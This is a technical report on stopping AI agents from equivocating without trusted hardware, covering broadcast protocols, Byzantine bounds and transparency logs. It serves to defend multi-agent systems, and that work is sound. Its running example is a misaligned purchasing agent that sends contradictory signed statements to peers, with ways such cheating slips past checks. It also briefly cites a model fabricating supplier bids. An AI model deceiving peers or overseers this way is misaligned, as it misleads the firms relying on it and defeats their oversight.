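# Preventing equivocation without trusted hardware: transparency logs, gossip, witnesses and blockchains for groups of AI agents

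## What equivocation is and what preventing it makes possible

In distributed computing, equivocation means sending conflicting statements to different recipients who should all receive the same one. A storage server equivocates when it shows two clients different histories of the same file. A buyer equivocates by spending one digital coin twice, and a vote tallier does so by telling a voter that their ballot was counted and an election official that it was not. The term comes from *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007). *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) argued that many ordinary forms of cheating and fraud depend on equivocation.

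Equivocation is also a problem among AI agents, which are programs built on language models that act for a person or a firm and increasingly exchange messages. A small trusted chip in each machine can rule it out. Software can do part of this job. Recipients can echo messages to each other, operators can publish logs that nobody can rewrite undetected, readers and outside witnesses can compare copies of those logs, and blockchains can hold a single public record. Some of these methods prevent equivocation, while others only expose it afterwards. Much of that difference stems from a theorem about how many agents a group needs.

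### Five purchasing agents

Suppose five firms each run an AI agent that buys parts, and the agents, called S, B, C, D and E, pool their orders. S coordinates the group. It numbers and signs its statements, and is supposed to send the same version of each one to all the other agents. But S is misaligned, meaning that it pursues an aim its owner did not intend. It sends B "supplier X approved" as statement 7, and sends C "supplier X rejected" under the same number.

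B and C each check the signature on the message they received and find it genuine. B then places the joint order with X, while C commits its budget to a rival supplier. Neither has made a mistake. The two messages contradict each other, but each agent has only one of them and so can't see the contradiction.

Equivocation is narrower than lying. If S told all four colleagues that X had passed a safety audit that never took place, S would be lying without equivocating, and no mechanism against equivocation would stop it. AI agents do invent such things. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while running a simulated vending business, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Preventing equivocation still forces S to tell everyone the same lie, including any agent that knows it is false.

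### Faults, networks and signatures

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may deviate from the protocol in any way, whether because it is misaligned, compromised or broken. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to language-model agents, including both those that follow the protocol but get their answers wrong and adversarial ones that may, for instance, send inconsistent information to different neighbors. The other agents cannot tell which kind they are dealing with.

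The group has n agents and must withstand up to f Byzantine ones. Here n = 5 and f = 2, so S may have one accomplice, and the honest agents do not know who it is.

The system's designers assume a value of f in advance. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) objects that the share of compromised agents can grow while a system runs, as one agent infects the next with a malicious prompt. It also concludes that the classical guarantees do not apply to language models, because their outputs are random and opaque. That conclusion seems too strong for equivocation, because ordinary deterministic code around the model can number, sign and compare messages however erratic the model is. The objection about f is harder to dismiss. If S can persuade both D and E to join it, then f = 2 was too low and the guarantees that depend on it no longer hold.

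The network, as well as the agents, determines what B can conclude from a missing message. In a synchronous network, message delay has a known upper limit, so if an expected message hasn't arrived by then, B knows the sender didn't send it on time. In an asynchronous network, messages between honest agents arrive eventually, but with no limit on the delay, B can't tell a slow agent from one that has crashed while it waits.

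If messages are signed and there is a known limit on how long they take to arrive, a broadcast can survive any number of Byzantine participants. *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (2021) recounts this classical result. Recipients forward what they received and wait for the time limit to pass in each of f + 1 rounds, where f is the maximum number of Byzantine participants. However, Ben-David and Nayak observe in *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (2021) that a limit safe enough to rely on often has to be very long, which makes the protocol slow.

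Hash functions and digital signatures recur throughout this report. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same fingerprint. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. If B forwards a statement signed by S, C can verify it too. This property is called transferable authentication. *uBFT* (2022) contrasts it with message authentication codes, which rely on a secret that S shares with one recipient, so B can be sure that a message came from S but cannot convince C.

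All of this assumes that nobody can forge a signature. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, but said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. A system that relies on signatures to catch equivocation would do well to use those standards.

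### The definition, and how many agents it saves

In 2012 Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let valid_p(k, m) be true when agent p generated message m under the number k and k validates m. Non-equivocation is then the guarantee that

valid_p(k, m) and valid_p(k, m′) ⇒ m = m′.

If p is S and k is 7, at most one of "approved" and "rejected" can be valid. Ordinary signatures don't guarantee this because, although each signature fits only one message, S can sign any number of messages numbered 7, and all of them will pass B's and C's checks. Preventing equivocation therefore requires a mechanism that makes the second message fail.

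Clement and colleagues then asked how much this guarantee helps with reliable broadcast in an asynchronous network. Reliable broadcast, which is stronger than some kinds of broadcast and weaker than others, requires that all honest agents eventually accept an honest sender's message, that no two honest agents accept different messages, and that once one honest agent accepts a message, all the others eventually accept it too. If the sender is Byzantine, the honest agents may accept no message at all.

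| What the agents have | Agents needed | For f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tool | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 7 |
| Non-equivocation alone | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 7 |
| Signatures alone | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 7 |
| Non-equivocation and signatures | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 5 |

With both tools, the five purchasing agents can withstand two Byzantine members. With only one of the tools, they can withstand one, and would need two more firms to withstand two. This result corrected a belief behind the earlier hardware proposals, that non-equivocation alone reduced the number of members needed. The reduction also depended on the signatures in those designs. *Recipe* (2025), a design for replicated cloud services, still builds on the result, taking the two properties as its basic requirements.

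The proofs are short and apply directly to the five agents. Suppose first that the agents have only signatures. Any two agents may have crashed, so C must be able to decide based on what S and E say when B and D are silent, and B and D must be able to do the same when C is silent. Now suppose S and E are Byzantine. They behave toward C as honest agents would if statement 7 were "rejected", and toward B and D as if it were "approved", while the network is slow between C and the other two. C cannot tell this delay from a crash of B and D, so it accepts "rejected", while B and D accept "approved". The two signatures prove that S equivocated once the delayed messages arrive, but the order has already gone out by then.

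Suppose instead that no agent can contradict itself, but no agent can pass on proof of what another one said. This time S is honest and B and D are the liars. S sends "rejected" to everyone, but messages from S and E to C are slow. B and D tell C that S said "approved". They tell everyone the same thing, so they never equivocate, and C has no signed message from S to check their claim. C can't wait to hear from S, because S may have said "approved" and then crashed along with E after B and D accepted it. In that case, reliable broadcast requires C to accept "approved" too. So C accepts "approved" while S accepts "rejected".

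This second half may have a loophole. Decentralized Thoughts' *Neither non-equivocation nor transferability alone is enough for tolerating minority corruptions* (2021) points out that the argument depends on C getting an honest sender's message wrong. A weaker form of broadcast, requiring only that honest agents agree with each other, might still be possible with non-equivocation alone and 2f + 1 agents.

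Together the tools block both attacks. C believes a report about S only if it comes with S's validated signature. B and D cannot forge that signature, and S cannot obtain a second validated signature for number 7. More generally, Clement and colleagues proved that the tools can convert any protocol that survives f crashed agents into one that survives f Byzantine agents, without adding agents. In the converted protocol, each message carries a sequence number and the signed messages that led to it. The recipient replays the sender's computation from the beginning and discards anything the protocol would not have produced, so a Byzantine agent can do little more than stop sending messages.

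They concede that replaying nearly the whole system for each message is impractical without heavy optimization. AI agents add another difficulty, because a recipient cannot reliably reproduce a language model's output. The replay could treat that output as an outside input, as the proof already does with requests from clients. It would then check whether S followed the messaging rules, but not whether S judged supplier X well.

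The saving also has a limit that matters for groups that vote. Suppose each of the five agents has its own verdict on X, and the group's result must reflect an honest agent's verdict. Ben-David and Nayak call this strong agreement. In an asynchronous network it needs more than 3f agents, even if faulty agents only crash, so tolerating two faulty agents takes at least seven agents with or without the chip.

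### The trusted chip as a baseline

Chun and colleagues proposed a sealed module holding a log that S can append to but never rewrite. Levin and colleagues reduced the module to a counter and a key. To attest to statement 7, the chip signs the statement's hash together with the number 7 and permanently advances its counter to 7, so it will never bind another message to that number. B and C reject any statement that lacks the chip's attestation, and they don't need to talk to each other.

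The chip adds little overhead, which makes it a demanding standard for software to meet. Levin and colleagues compared it with two software systems of the time, PeerReview and Nysiad, which assign a set of witnesses or guards to each machine. The extra communication per message grew with the square of the size of that set in those systems, but stayed constant with the chip.

If the five firms use the chip, they have to trust whoever made it, because each firm holds its own hardware and may be the cheat. Chun and colleagues distinguish this kind of situation from that of a bank that owns all its machines, which can set up the trusted modules itself and only has to fear intruders. The hardware is also fallible. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, and cites an earlier physical attack, TEE.fail,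 that recovered an attestation key from Intel's TDX technology. A bare counter is far simpler than these devices and should be easier to protect. But if S's owner extracts the key from S's chip, S can again issue two valid statements numbered 7.

### Preventing, detecting and proving

With a working chip, C never receives a valid "rejected" once S has bound "approved" to number 7. Many software alternatives give a weaker guarantee: S can send both statements, but somebody finds out later, depending on when the two are compared. If B and C never compare what they received, they may learn of the contradiction only when the invoices conflict.

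Comparing messages may not be enough to show who is at fault. Suppose S's messages are unsigned. If B remembers "approved" and C reports "rejected", B cannot rule out that C made its version up. If S signed both statements, they are enough to prove that S equivocated. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks*, call such evidence a proof of culpability, meaning a set of messages that a correct participant would never send together. D, an auditor or the firm that owns S can check it without trusting either B or C. Equivocation is unusual in that the agent's own messages are enough to prove it. Proving that an agent sent something without having received the messages that would justify it requires knowing what reached that agent, which its own messages may not reveal.

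Proof also makes repair possible. *Recover from Excessive Faults in Partially-Synchronous BFT SMR* (Gong, Camilo and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for replicated ledgers in which honest participants have already committed to contradictory records. The honest ones identify the culprits, expel them and merge back into a single history while keeping past progress. In tests with seven replicas, throughput returned to normal after the recovery. The procedure can repair a ledger, but it can't bring back parts that supplier X has already shipped, so late detection is most useful where the group can still reverse what it did. The PeerReview paper argues that the certainty of being detected also deters cheating, but this assumes that S, or the firm behind it, has something to lose.

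Three things matter to B and C: when they can know that no other statement 7 exists, whose honesty that knowledge depends on, and what happens if the network between them is cut. With the chip, they know on receipt, but they depend on the chip's maker and on the chip's resistance to tampering. During a cut, S still cannot contradict itself, but it can leave C with no statement, and Ben-David and Nayak prove that trusted counters and logs cannot in general get a message across the cut. Preventing equivocation in software is harder, because a cut between B and C is the condition that makes the attack with two signatures possible. Five agents without chips, two of them Byzantine, are too few to meet the 2012 bound in an asynchronous network, so no protocol among the five can give them reliable broadcast. They have to bring in more agents or outside parties, find a time limit they can trust,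 or accept that they will sometimes wait indefinitely or learn of a contradiction too late.

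## What a shared broadcast channel provides, and what it takes to build one in software

If S could reach its colleagues only through a channel that delivers the same messages to all of them, it could not tell B one thing and C another. The five purchasing agents have only private links, so S can send different text on each. Agents can imitate a shared channel by repeating to each other what they received, but this works only if the group is large enough or messages reliably arrive on time.

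### Echoing what the sender said

The standard method for an asynchronous network is echo broadcast. S sends statement 7 to everyone. Each agent then sends all the others an echo of the first version it receives, and never echoes a different version with the same number. An agent accepts a version once q different agents, called a quorum, have echoed it.

The size of q decides whether this is safe. Suppose B accepts "approved" because one quorum echoed it, and C accepts "rejected" because another quorum did. Two sets of q agents have 2q places between them and only n agents to fill them, so they share at least 2q − n members. Those members echoed both versions, which honest agents never do. If there must be more than f of them, the situation cannot arise, so safety requires

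2q − n > f.

A large q would satisfy this easily. But up to f agents may never echo anything. To be sure of making progress, the group can only wait for as many echoes as the honest agents alone will supply:

q ≤ n − f.

Substituting the largest permitted q into the safety condition gives 2(n − f) − n > f, which simplifies to n > 3f, or n ≥ 3f + 1. Clement and colleagues found the same bound for agents with signatures alone.

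For five agents and f = 2, safety requires 2q > 7, so q must be at least 4, but only three agents are sure to answer. If S is honest and B and D have crashed, then S, C and E echo the statement to each other and wait forever for a fourth echo. Lowering q to 3 avoids this wait but allows the attack. S sends "approved" to B and D and "rejected" to C, and then S and its accomplice E echo to each agent the version S sent it. B counts echoes from itself, D and S, while C counts echoes from itself, S and E. B and C each have a quorum and accept different statements, because the only agent in both quorums is S, which is dishonest.

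Adding two more firms, with agents F and G, would solve the problem. With n = 7 and q = 5, any two quorums share at least three agents, of which at most two are Byzantine, and at least five agents will always answer. Suppose S tells B, D and F "approved" and tells C and G "rejected". Then "rejected" can collect at most four echoes, two from honest agents and two from Byzantine ones, so nobody accepts it.

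The five agents could also keep q = 4 and accept the risk of getting stuck. They would then never accept contradictory versions, even with two Byzantine members, and would still make progress as long as no more than one agent stayed silent. This may be better than recruiting two more firms if the joint order can wait for a person to investigate why agents have gone silent.

With echoes alone, S and E in the group of seven can send their echoes of "approved" only to B, which then has five and accepts, while the other honest agents have three and keep waiting. Gabriel Bracha's reliable broadcast, from the 1980s, fixes this by adding a round of votes, as Decentralized Thoughts' *Living with Asynchrony* (2020) explains. An agent votes for a version after receiving n − f echoes of it, or after receiving f + 1 votes for it, since at least one of those voters must be honest. It accepts the version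 after n − f votes. So if B accepts after five votes, at least three came from honest agents, which sent their votes to everyone. Three votes are enough to make the remaining honest agents vote too, so all of them eventually receive five.

This protocol works without signatures as long as each agent knows who is at the other end of each link, but it needs many messages. For one statement among seven agents, S sends six messages, and the group then exchanges 42 echoes and 42 votes.

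C learns that something is wrong when the first echo of "approved" reaches it, usually one message delay after B received its copy. If the echo includes S's signature, C holds both signed versions and can prove that S equivocated. If the network delays the echo, C learns later, but it won't have accepted "rejected" in the meantime.

### Relaying signatures against a deadline

Five agents are enough if they know an upper limit on message delay. They can then work in rounds of that length. In the obvious protocol, S sends its signed statement in the first round and everyone forwards it in the second. Each agent then accepts the statement if it has seen exactly one version. If S sends contradictory versions to B and C in the first round, they exchange them in the second and both find out.

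Decentralized Thoughts (2019) describes how S can still cheat. S stays silent until the last round, then sends "approved" only to B. B has seen only one version, so it accepts, but no rounds remain for B to tell the others, who have seen nothing.

*Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1982) solves this by making a message's validity depend on when it arrives. A version that arrives in round r counts only if r different agents have signed it, beginning with S. An agent that receives a valid version adds its own signature and sends the result to everyone in the next round. This continues for f + 1 rounds, or three rounds when f = 2. A version that reaches B in round 3 therefore needs three signatures. At most two of the signers are Byzantine, so at least one is honest and sent the version to everyone in time. As a result, no honest agent can be the only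 one that knows of a version.

When the rounds are over, an agent that has seen exactly one valid version accepts it, and an agent that has seen none or several records S as faulty. All honest agents reach the same conclusion. Each needs to relay at most two versions, because two are enough to prove that S is faulty. This keeps the number of messages proportional to n², where earlier protocols needed exponentially many.

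B and C receive conflicting versions of statement 7 in round 1 and exchange them in round 2. With a delay limit of ten seconds, both would hold proof against S within twenty seconds, and the whole group would record S as faulty after thirty. Ordinary code can relay the messages, so the limit has to cover the time taken by the network and that code, but not the time a language model takes to generate a response.

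The protocol works for any f below n. Dolev and Strong also proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee the same result in f rounds or fewer if at least two agents are honest, even if the faulty agents only fail to relay messages. *Expected Constant Round Byzantine Broadcast under Dishonest Majority* (Wan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized protocol whose expected number of rounds grows with (n/(n − f))². It offers little benefit to a group of five agents, but the benefit is large for a thousand. If half the agents are Byzantine, the expected number of rounds is about the same for a thousand agents as for ten, whereas Dolev and Strong's protocol would need 501 rounds for the thousand.

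Stopping equivocation alone takes less time. Dolev and Strong remark that two rounds suffice for a weaker goal called Crusader agreement, in which some honest agents may conclude that the sender is faulty, but all those that accept a version accept the same one. Each purchasing agent could forward the version S sent it in round 1, then accept that version unless a conflicting one signed by S arrives by the end of round 2. If S sent B and C different versions, neither would accept. This works for any number of Byzantine agents, since an honest agent that might accept a version has always forwarded it in time. However, if B accepts a statement, it can't be sure that everyone else did too.

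All of this depends on the delay limit. *Granular Synchrony* (Giridharan, Abraham and colleagues, 2024) notes that a single late message violates the assumption, and the protocol's designers must then count the sender or the recipient as one of the faulty agents. Late messages are especially harmful in Dolev and Strong's protocol. B's countersigned "approved" has two signatures, so it counts in round 2 but not in round 3. If it reaches C a moment late, C must ignore it, even though it gives C the evidence that S equivocated. If the network delays all messages to and from C in this way, C accepts "rejected" while B accepts "approved".

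Blum, Katz and Loss (2019), in *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees*, worked out how much protection a group can keep when its delay limit fails. They studied agreement, in which every agent starts with its own input, and asked for a protocol that withstands t_s Byzantine agents while messages are punctual and t_a when they are not. Such a protocol exists exactly when

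t_a + 2·t_s < n.

With n = 5 and t_s = 2, t_a has to be zero, so five agents that must withstand two traitors in good conditions cannot be sure of withstanding even one in bad conditions. Adding a sixth firm would raise t_a to one. The same paper also shows that in Dolev and Strong's broadcast, if S is honest, late messages can make an agent miss S's statement but never make it accept a different one.

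Some slow links are tolerable. Giridharan and colleagues analyze networks in which some links always meet the limit and the others start to do so only after some unknown time. For five agents and f = 2, their condition for Byzantine consensus requires that the three honest agents can still reach each other over punctual links, whichever two agents are Byzantine. So two of the group's ten links may be slow if they share no agent. The paper describes networks inside data centers as mostly punctual, and the internet as mostly well behaved but open to large fluctuations and to attack. Five separate firms would probably rely on the internet.

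The protocol also gives an auditor who was offline no way to check whether a chain of signatures arrived in time, because B can't prove when it received one. As long as fewer than half the agents are Byzantine, the auditor can ask all five and believe what three of them report. Decentralized Thoughts notes that this fails once half or more may be lying.

Wan and colleagues describe another attack, which is possible if the attacker can take over S partway through. The attacker waits to see what S sends while it is still honest. If the attacker doesn't like the statement, they take control of S and sign a contradictory version, and the group discards both. The attacker has then cancelled a true statement, though without making anyone accept a false one. Malicious prompts make this a realistic danger for AI agents.

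### What an outside channel would add

Suppose somebody offers the five agents a channel from outside. Ben-David and Nayak, whose work on the limits of trusted counters came up earlier, distinguish two things it could provide.

Sequenced reliable broadcast is reliable broadcast for a numbered series of messages. Honest agents accept messages in order, so none accepts number 7 before numbers 1 to 6. Nobody accepts a message the sender never broadcast. Ben-David and Nayak prove that a channel with these properties can serve as a trusted counter. S attests to a statement by broadcasting it, and B treats the attestation as valid once the channel has delivered it. But the channel only guarantees that messages arrive eventually, with no deadline, so B may have to act before the message comes.

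Unidirectional communication does constrain timing, but it sets no limit in seconds. The agents again proceed in rounds. Whenever two honest agents send each other messages in the same round, at least one of them must receive the other's message before moving to the next round. This one-way guarantee is enough to defeat the attack on a divided network. If B forwards "approved" and C forwards "rejected" in the same round, at least one of them discovers the contradiction before the next round.

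Sequenced reliable broadcast cannot produce such rounds in an asynchronous network when f is 2 or more and n > 2f. We can see why by dividing the five agents into three groups, B alone, C alone, and the trio S, D and E, and assuming this time that the trio is honest.

- **B has crashed, and C's messages to the trio are slow.** The trio has heard from neither B nor C. Since both could have crashed, it must move on to the next round. C has heard from everyone but B, so it must move on as well.
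- **C has crashed, and B's messages to the trio are slow.** By the same reasoning, the trio moves on, and B moves on without having heard from C.
- **Nobody has crashed, but everything that B and C send to other agents is slow.** To C, this looks exactly as if B had crashed. To B, it looks as if C had crashed. The trio can't tell the difference either. All five move on, and neither B nor C has received the other's message.

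The broadcast channel meets its guarantee throughout, because it eventually delivers the slow messages. The argument doesn't work for f = 1, since each agent can then wait for messages from all but one of the group and so cannot miss both B and C. Ben-David and Nayak show that when f = 1, one round of sending and one of forwarding are enough to build a unidirectional round from reliable broadcast.

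Shared memory does provide unidirectional rounds for larger f. Each agent has a register, a storage slot that only its owner can write to and everyone can read. In each round, an agent writes its message in its own register, then reads all the others. If B finishes writing before C does, C will find B's message, because C starts reading only after it has written. Likewise, B will find C's message if C finishes first. So at least one of them always sees the other's message, however slow the network is.

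A register does not by itself stop S from equivocating. S could write "approved", wait for B to read it, and overwrite it with "rejected" before C looks. *The Impact of RDMA on Agreement* (Aguilera, Ben-David and colleagues, 2019) describes a protocol that prevents this by making the readers compare what they read. B copies S's signed statement into its own register, adds its signature, and reads what the others have copied. If B finds f + 1 matching copies and no conflicting one, it assembles them into a proof and publishes it. B accepts the statement once it has f + 1 such proofs from different agents. Honest agents cannot assemble contradictory proofs, because one of them would have seen the other's copy. The method needs only n ≥ 2f + 1, so a group of five can withstand two Byzantine agents. If those two are S and E, they might assemble a false proof, but they can't supply the three proofs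 B needs without an honest agent.

RDMA, the technology in the paper's title, lets one machine in a data center read another's memory directly, and the hardware enforces who may write where. Memories may fail, so agents write to several and wait for a majority to respond, which takes three memories to survive the loss of one. Aguilera and colleagues assume that a memory may crash but never returns false contents. *uBFT*, a system built on the same principle, needs less than a mebibyte of such memory and processes a request in as little as ten microseconds. It is at least fifty times faster than MinBFT, a comparable system that relies on Intel's SGX enclaves, though it achieves this speed by avoiding signatures and the shared memory unless something goes wrong. Its security still depends on trusted machines, but these are a few memory servers that do little except store data and check permissions,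 rather than a chip in every agent.

These proofs concern hardware, but the reasoning seems to carry over to software. If so, a public board on which every agent posts before it reads would be stronger than a trusted counter in each agent. The counter guarantees that S has only one valid statement 7. The board also guarantees that at least one of B and C sees the other's post. This holds only if all readers see the same board, and see every post as soon as the board has confirmed it. If the board's operator shows B a copy without C's posts and shows C a copy without B's, the operator is equivocating as S could at the start, and posting before reading accomplishes nothing.

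### One agent's statement or everyone's verdict

How much such a channel helps depends on what the group wants to agree on. In weak Byzantine agreement, all honest agents must settle on the same value. If no agent is faulty, that value must come from one of them, but otherwise it need not. This is enough if the group only needs to know which statement S made. If the agents vote on supplier X, they need the strong agreement described earlier, which rules out a verdict that only S and E hold.

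The table gives the number of agents needed when all of them can sign messages and choose between two verdicts, with the number for f = 2 in brackets.

| Setting | Weak agreement | Strong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous, private links only | 3f + 1 (7) | 3f + 1 (7) |
| Asynchronous, with trusted counters | 2f + 1 (5) | 3f + 1 (7) |
| Asynchronous, with single-writer registers | 2f + 1 (5) | 3f + 1 (7) |
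| Synchronous, private links only | f + 1 (3) | 2f + 1 (5) |

In the asynchronous rows, the agents are guaranteed to finish only under a further assumption, such as random choices or a network that eventually delivers messages on time.

Registers are more powerful than counters, but they don't lower the number of agents needed for strong agreement, because preventing equivocation doesn't stop S and E from giving everyone the same false verdict. In an asynchronous group of five, C can count on hearing from only three agents, and two of those may be S and E, both saying "reject". With seven agents, C hears from at least five, of which at least three are honest.

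With synchrony, five agents are enough, because C can wait for the deadline and then treat silence as a fault. Each agent broadcasts its verdict with Dolev and Strong's protocol, so all honest agents end up with the same list of verdicts and can take the majority. Katz notes that this method works whenever fewer than half the agents are Byzantine, and that with half or more Byzantine, agreement of this kind makes no sense, although broadcast from a single sender still does. A group that votes and can't rely on deadlines therefore gains less from a log or a board than a group that follows a coordinator.

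### Channels that reach only some of the agents

Real networks often provide something between private links and a channel that reaches everyone. For example, a radio transmission reaches every receiver in range. *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya, 2019) studies synchronous networks in which all of an agent's neighbors hear the same messages from it. Without signatures, private links require at least 3f + 1 agents and a network that stays connected when any 2f of them drop out. With local broadcast, each agent needs at least 2f neighbors, and the network must stay connected when any ⌊3f/2⌋ agents (3f/2 rounded down) drop out. An earlier paper, *Byzantine Consensus under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan and Vaidya, 2019), had shown that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient.

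For f = 1, five agents in a ring are enough. Suppose they sit in the order S, B, C, D, E, and S sends D a message both ways around the ring, through B and C and through E. If C alters the message, B overhears the altered version and reports it to S. S can't tell whether B or C is lying, but one of them must be, so S knows E is honest and can trust what D sends back through E. For f = 2, each agent needs four neighbors, so in a group of five everyone must be able to hear everyone else.

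Khan and colleagues also consider groups in which only t of the f Byzantine agents can send different messages to different neighbors. When all agents are directly connected, their conditions reduce to n ≥ 2f + t + 1, so the group needs one more member for each Byzantine agent that can equivocate. For f = 2, it needs five agents if neither Byzantine agent can equivocate, six if one can and seven if both can. These figures assume that agents don't sign their messages. In a synchronous network, signatures reduce the requirement to 2f + 1 even over private links, so local broadcast doesn't reduce the number of agents needed by firms whose agents sign their messages and can rely on a delay limit.

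Related work studies partial broadcast, where small sets of participants share channels. Khan and colleagues describe studies in which all sets of three participants, or only some of them, share a channel, and mention tight bounds, for large networks, on how many three-way channels a group needs. For the purchasing agents, a channel joining S, B and C would immediately expose the contradiction over statement 7, but one joining S, D and E would not help B and C until D compared what it had received with what they had.

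Group chat software generally sends each member a separate copy of every message, so a dishonest or compromised server could show B and C different conversations. The five firms could use a group chat as a shared channel only if they trusted whoever runs it. Every software substitute for the channel relies on some assumption like this from outside the group. Dolev and Strong's protocol needs a network that delivers messages within the delay limit. Echo broadcast with seven agents needs two more firms, and the number of traitors must not rise when they join. Public logs need readers who compare their copies, or independent witnesses who can be trusted not to sign two conflicting histories. Blockchains need honest participants to control most of the computing power or of the currency at stake, by a margin that depends on the design. The firms have to judge which of these assumptions would be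 hardest for S, its owner or an outside attacker to break.

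## How an append-only log commits its operator to one history

The five purchasing agents could give their statements to an outside operator who keeps them in one public list, and agree to ignore any statement that isn't on it. This helps only if the operator can't alter or remove an entry that somebody has already relied on. A transparency log is a public append-only list whose operator can prove that an entry is present and that no earlier entry has been altered or removed. The operator needs no special hardware, only a hash function and a signing key.

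### One hash for the whole list

The operator could hash the whole list at once and sign the result, but an agent that wanted to check one entry would then have to download all of them. Logs instead use a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs and then hashes the results in pairs, until a single root hash covers everything. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the exact rules. Their document, also known as RFC 9162, replaced RFC 6962, which builds the tree in the same way. If H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end, the rules are:

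- The hash of a single entry is H(0x00 ‖ entry).
- For a list of n > 1 entries, let k be the largest power of two smaller than n. The hash of the list is H(0x01 ‖ hash of the first k entries ‖ hash of the remaining n − k entries).

The second rule applies again to each part until only single entries remain. The leading bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish entries from joined hashes. Without them, an attacker could present two joined hashes from inside the tree as an entry.

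Suppose the log has seven entries, and the seventh is S's statement 7, "supplier X approved". The largest power of two below seven is four, so the tree first splits into entries 1 to 4 and entries 5 to 7. In the diagram, the digits after each H show which entries that hash covers.

```
                    root
                 /        \
            H1234          H567
           /     \        /    \
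        H12      H34    H56     H7
        /  \     /  \   /  \
      H1   H2  H3   H4 H5   H6
```

Changing one character of entry 2 would change H2, H12, H1234 and the root. The operator signs a tree head, which states the size of the log, its root and the time. The operator then can't produce a different list of seven entries that matches this tree head without finding two inputs with the same hash.

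### Two short proofs

Suppose B has received entry 7 and the tree head for size 7, but none of the other entries. The operator can prove that the entry is in the log by supplying two hashes, H56 and H1234. B computes H7 from the entry itself, then

H567 = H(0x01 ‖ H56 ‖ H7)

root = H(0x01 ‖ H1234 ‖ H567).

If the result equals the signed root, the entry is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof, and it also establishes the entry's position, since the position determines whether each supplied hash goes on the left or the right. Entry 4 would need three hashes, H3, H12 and H567, because it sits one level deeper.

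A consistency proof compares two tree heads. Suppose C has a tree head from when the log held six entries, with root H(0x01 ‖ H1234 ‖ H56). The operator sends C the hashes H1234, H56 and H7. C computes the old root from the first two and the new root from all three. If both match the roots in the tree heads, the first six entries are the same in both versions. If the operator had altered entry 2 between the two tree heads, the old and new roots would require different values of H1234, but C uses the same value in both calculations.

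The tree gains a level only when the log outgrows a power of two, so an inclusion proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. A consistency proof needs at most one more. For a log with a million entries, an inclusion proof has up to 20 hashes. *Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, 2025) reports that many of the logs that record website certificates hold more than two billion entries. At that size, an inclusion proof has up to 31 hashes, or 992 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

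### A certificate's path through the logs

Those logs belong to Certificate Transparency, the largest system of this kind. A website certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a domain name. Organizations called certification authorities issue certificates, and browsers rely on them to tell a bank's site from an impostor's. If an authority issues a certificate for the bank's name to someone else, the bank may never see it. Certificate Transparency makes such certificates public in five steps.

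1. The authority sends the content of the planned certificate to several logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the certificate. The website presents it to browsers, which check the signatures on the timestamps.
4. The operator adds the entry to the tree and signs a new tree head.
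5. Monitors download the new entries, check that each tree head is consistent with the last, and look for certificates that the owner of a domain did not request.

The system exposes wrongly issued certificates but doesn't prevent them. Ristić mentions twelve unauthorized certificates that one authority, Fina CA, issued between February 2024 and August 2025 for an internet address used by Cloudflare.

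Browser makers usually require two or more timestamps per certificate, according to *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). In late 2023, Chrome required timestamps from two accepted logs for certificates valid for up to 180 days and from three for longer ones, according to Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023). Browsers accept timestamps in place of inclusion proofs, according to the same article, because a timestamp lets the authority issue the certificate immediately. Website owners were used to getting certificates in seconds, but if an operator published one tree head a day, they would wait twelve hours on average for a certificate with an inclusion proof.

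But a timestamp proves only that the operator promised to log the certificate. A dishonest authority and enough dishonest operators can produce a certificate with valid timestamps and never put it in the logs. The browser accepts the certificate, and the bank can't find it in the logs. Chrome allows a merge delay of up to 24 hours, so for a day after the date on the timestamp, a missing entry isn't evidence of wrongdoing. Colluding operators can also choose the date, so the certificate can look new whenever a browser sees it.

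A browser could ask for an inclusion proof once the delay has passed, but this would tell the operator which website the user had visited. According to Educated Guesswork, no major browser was known to check these proofs by default. Chrome checks a small sample of connections, using a lookup that partly hides which timestamp it is checking. If Google should have seen the timestamp in a log but hasn't, Chrome uploads the certificate. This can catch a dishonest log after the fact, but it relies on Google to make sure operators keep their promises.

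S could exploit the same gap if B and C accepted timestamps. A dishonest operator could give S one timestamp for "approved" and another for "rejected", and nobody could fault the operator for failing to publish either for at least a day.

### Removing the delay

A newer design, the static log, requires the operator to add an entry before signing the timestamp. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* introduced the first implementation, Sunlight, which collects submissions and adds them to the tree once a second. A submission took about 700 milliseconds on average and 1.5 seconds at most. Cloudflare, which also operates logs, says signed tree heads are usually a few seconds apart.

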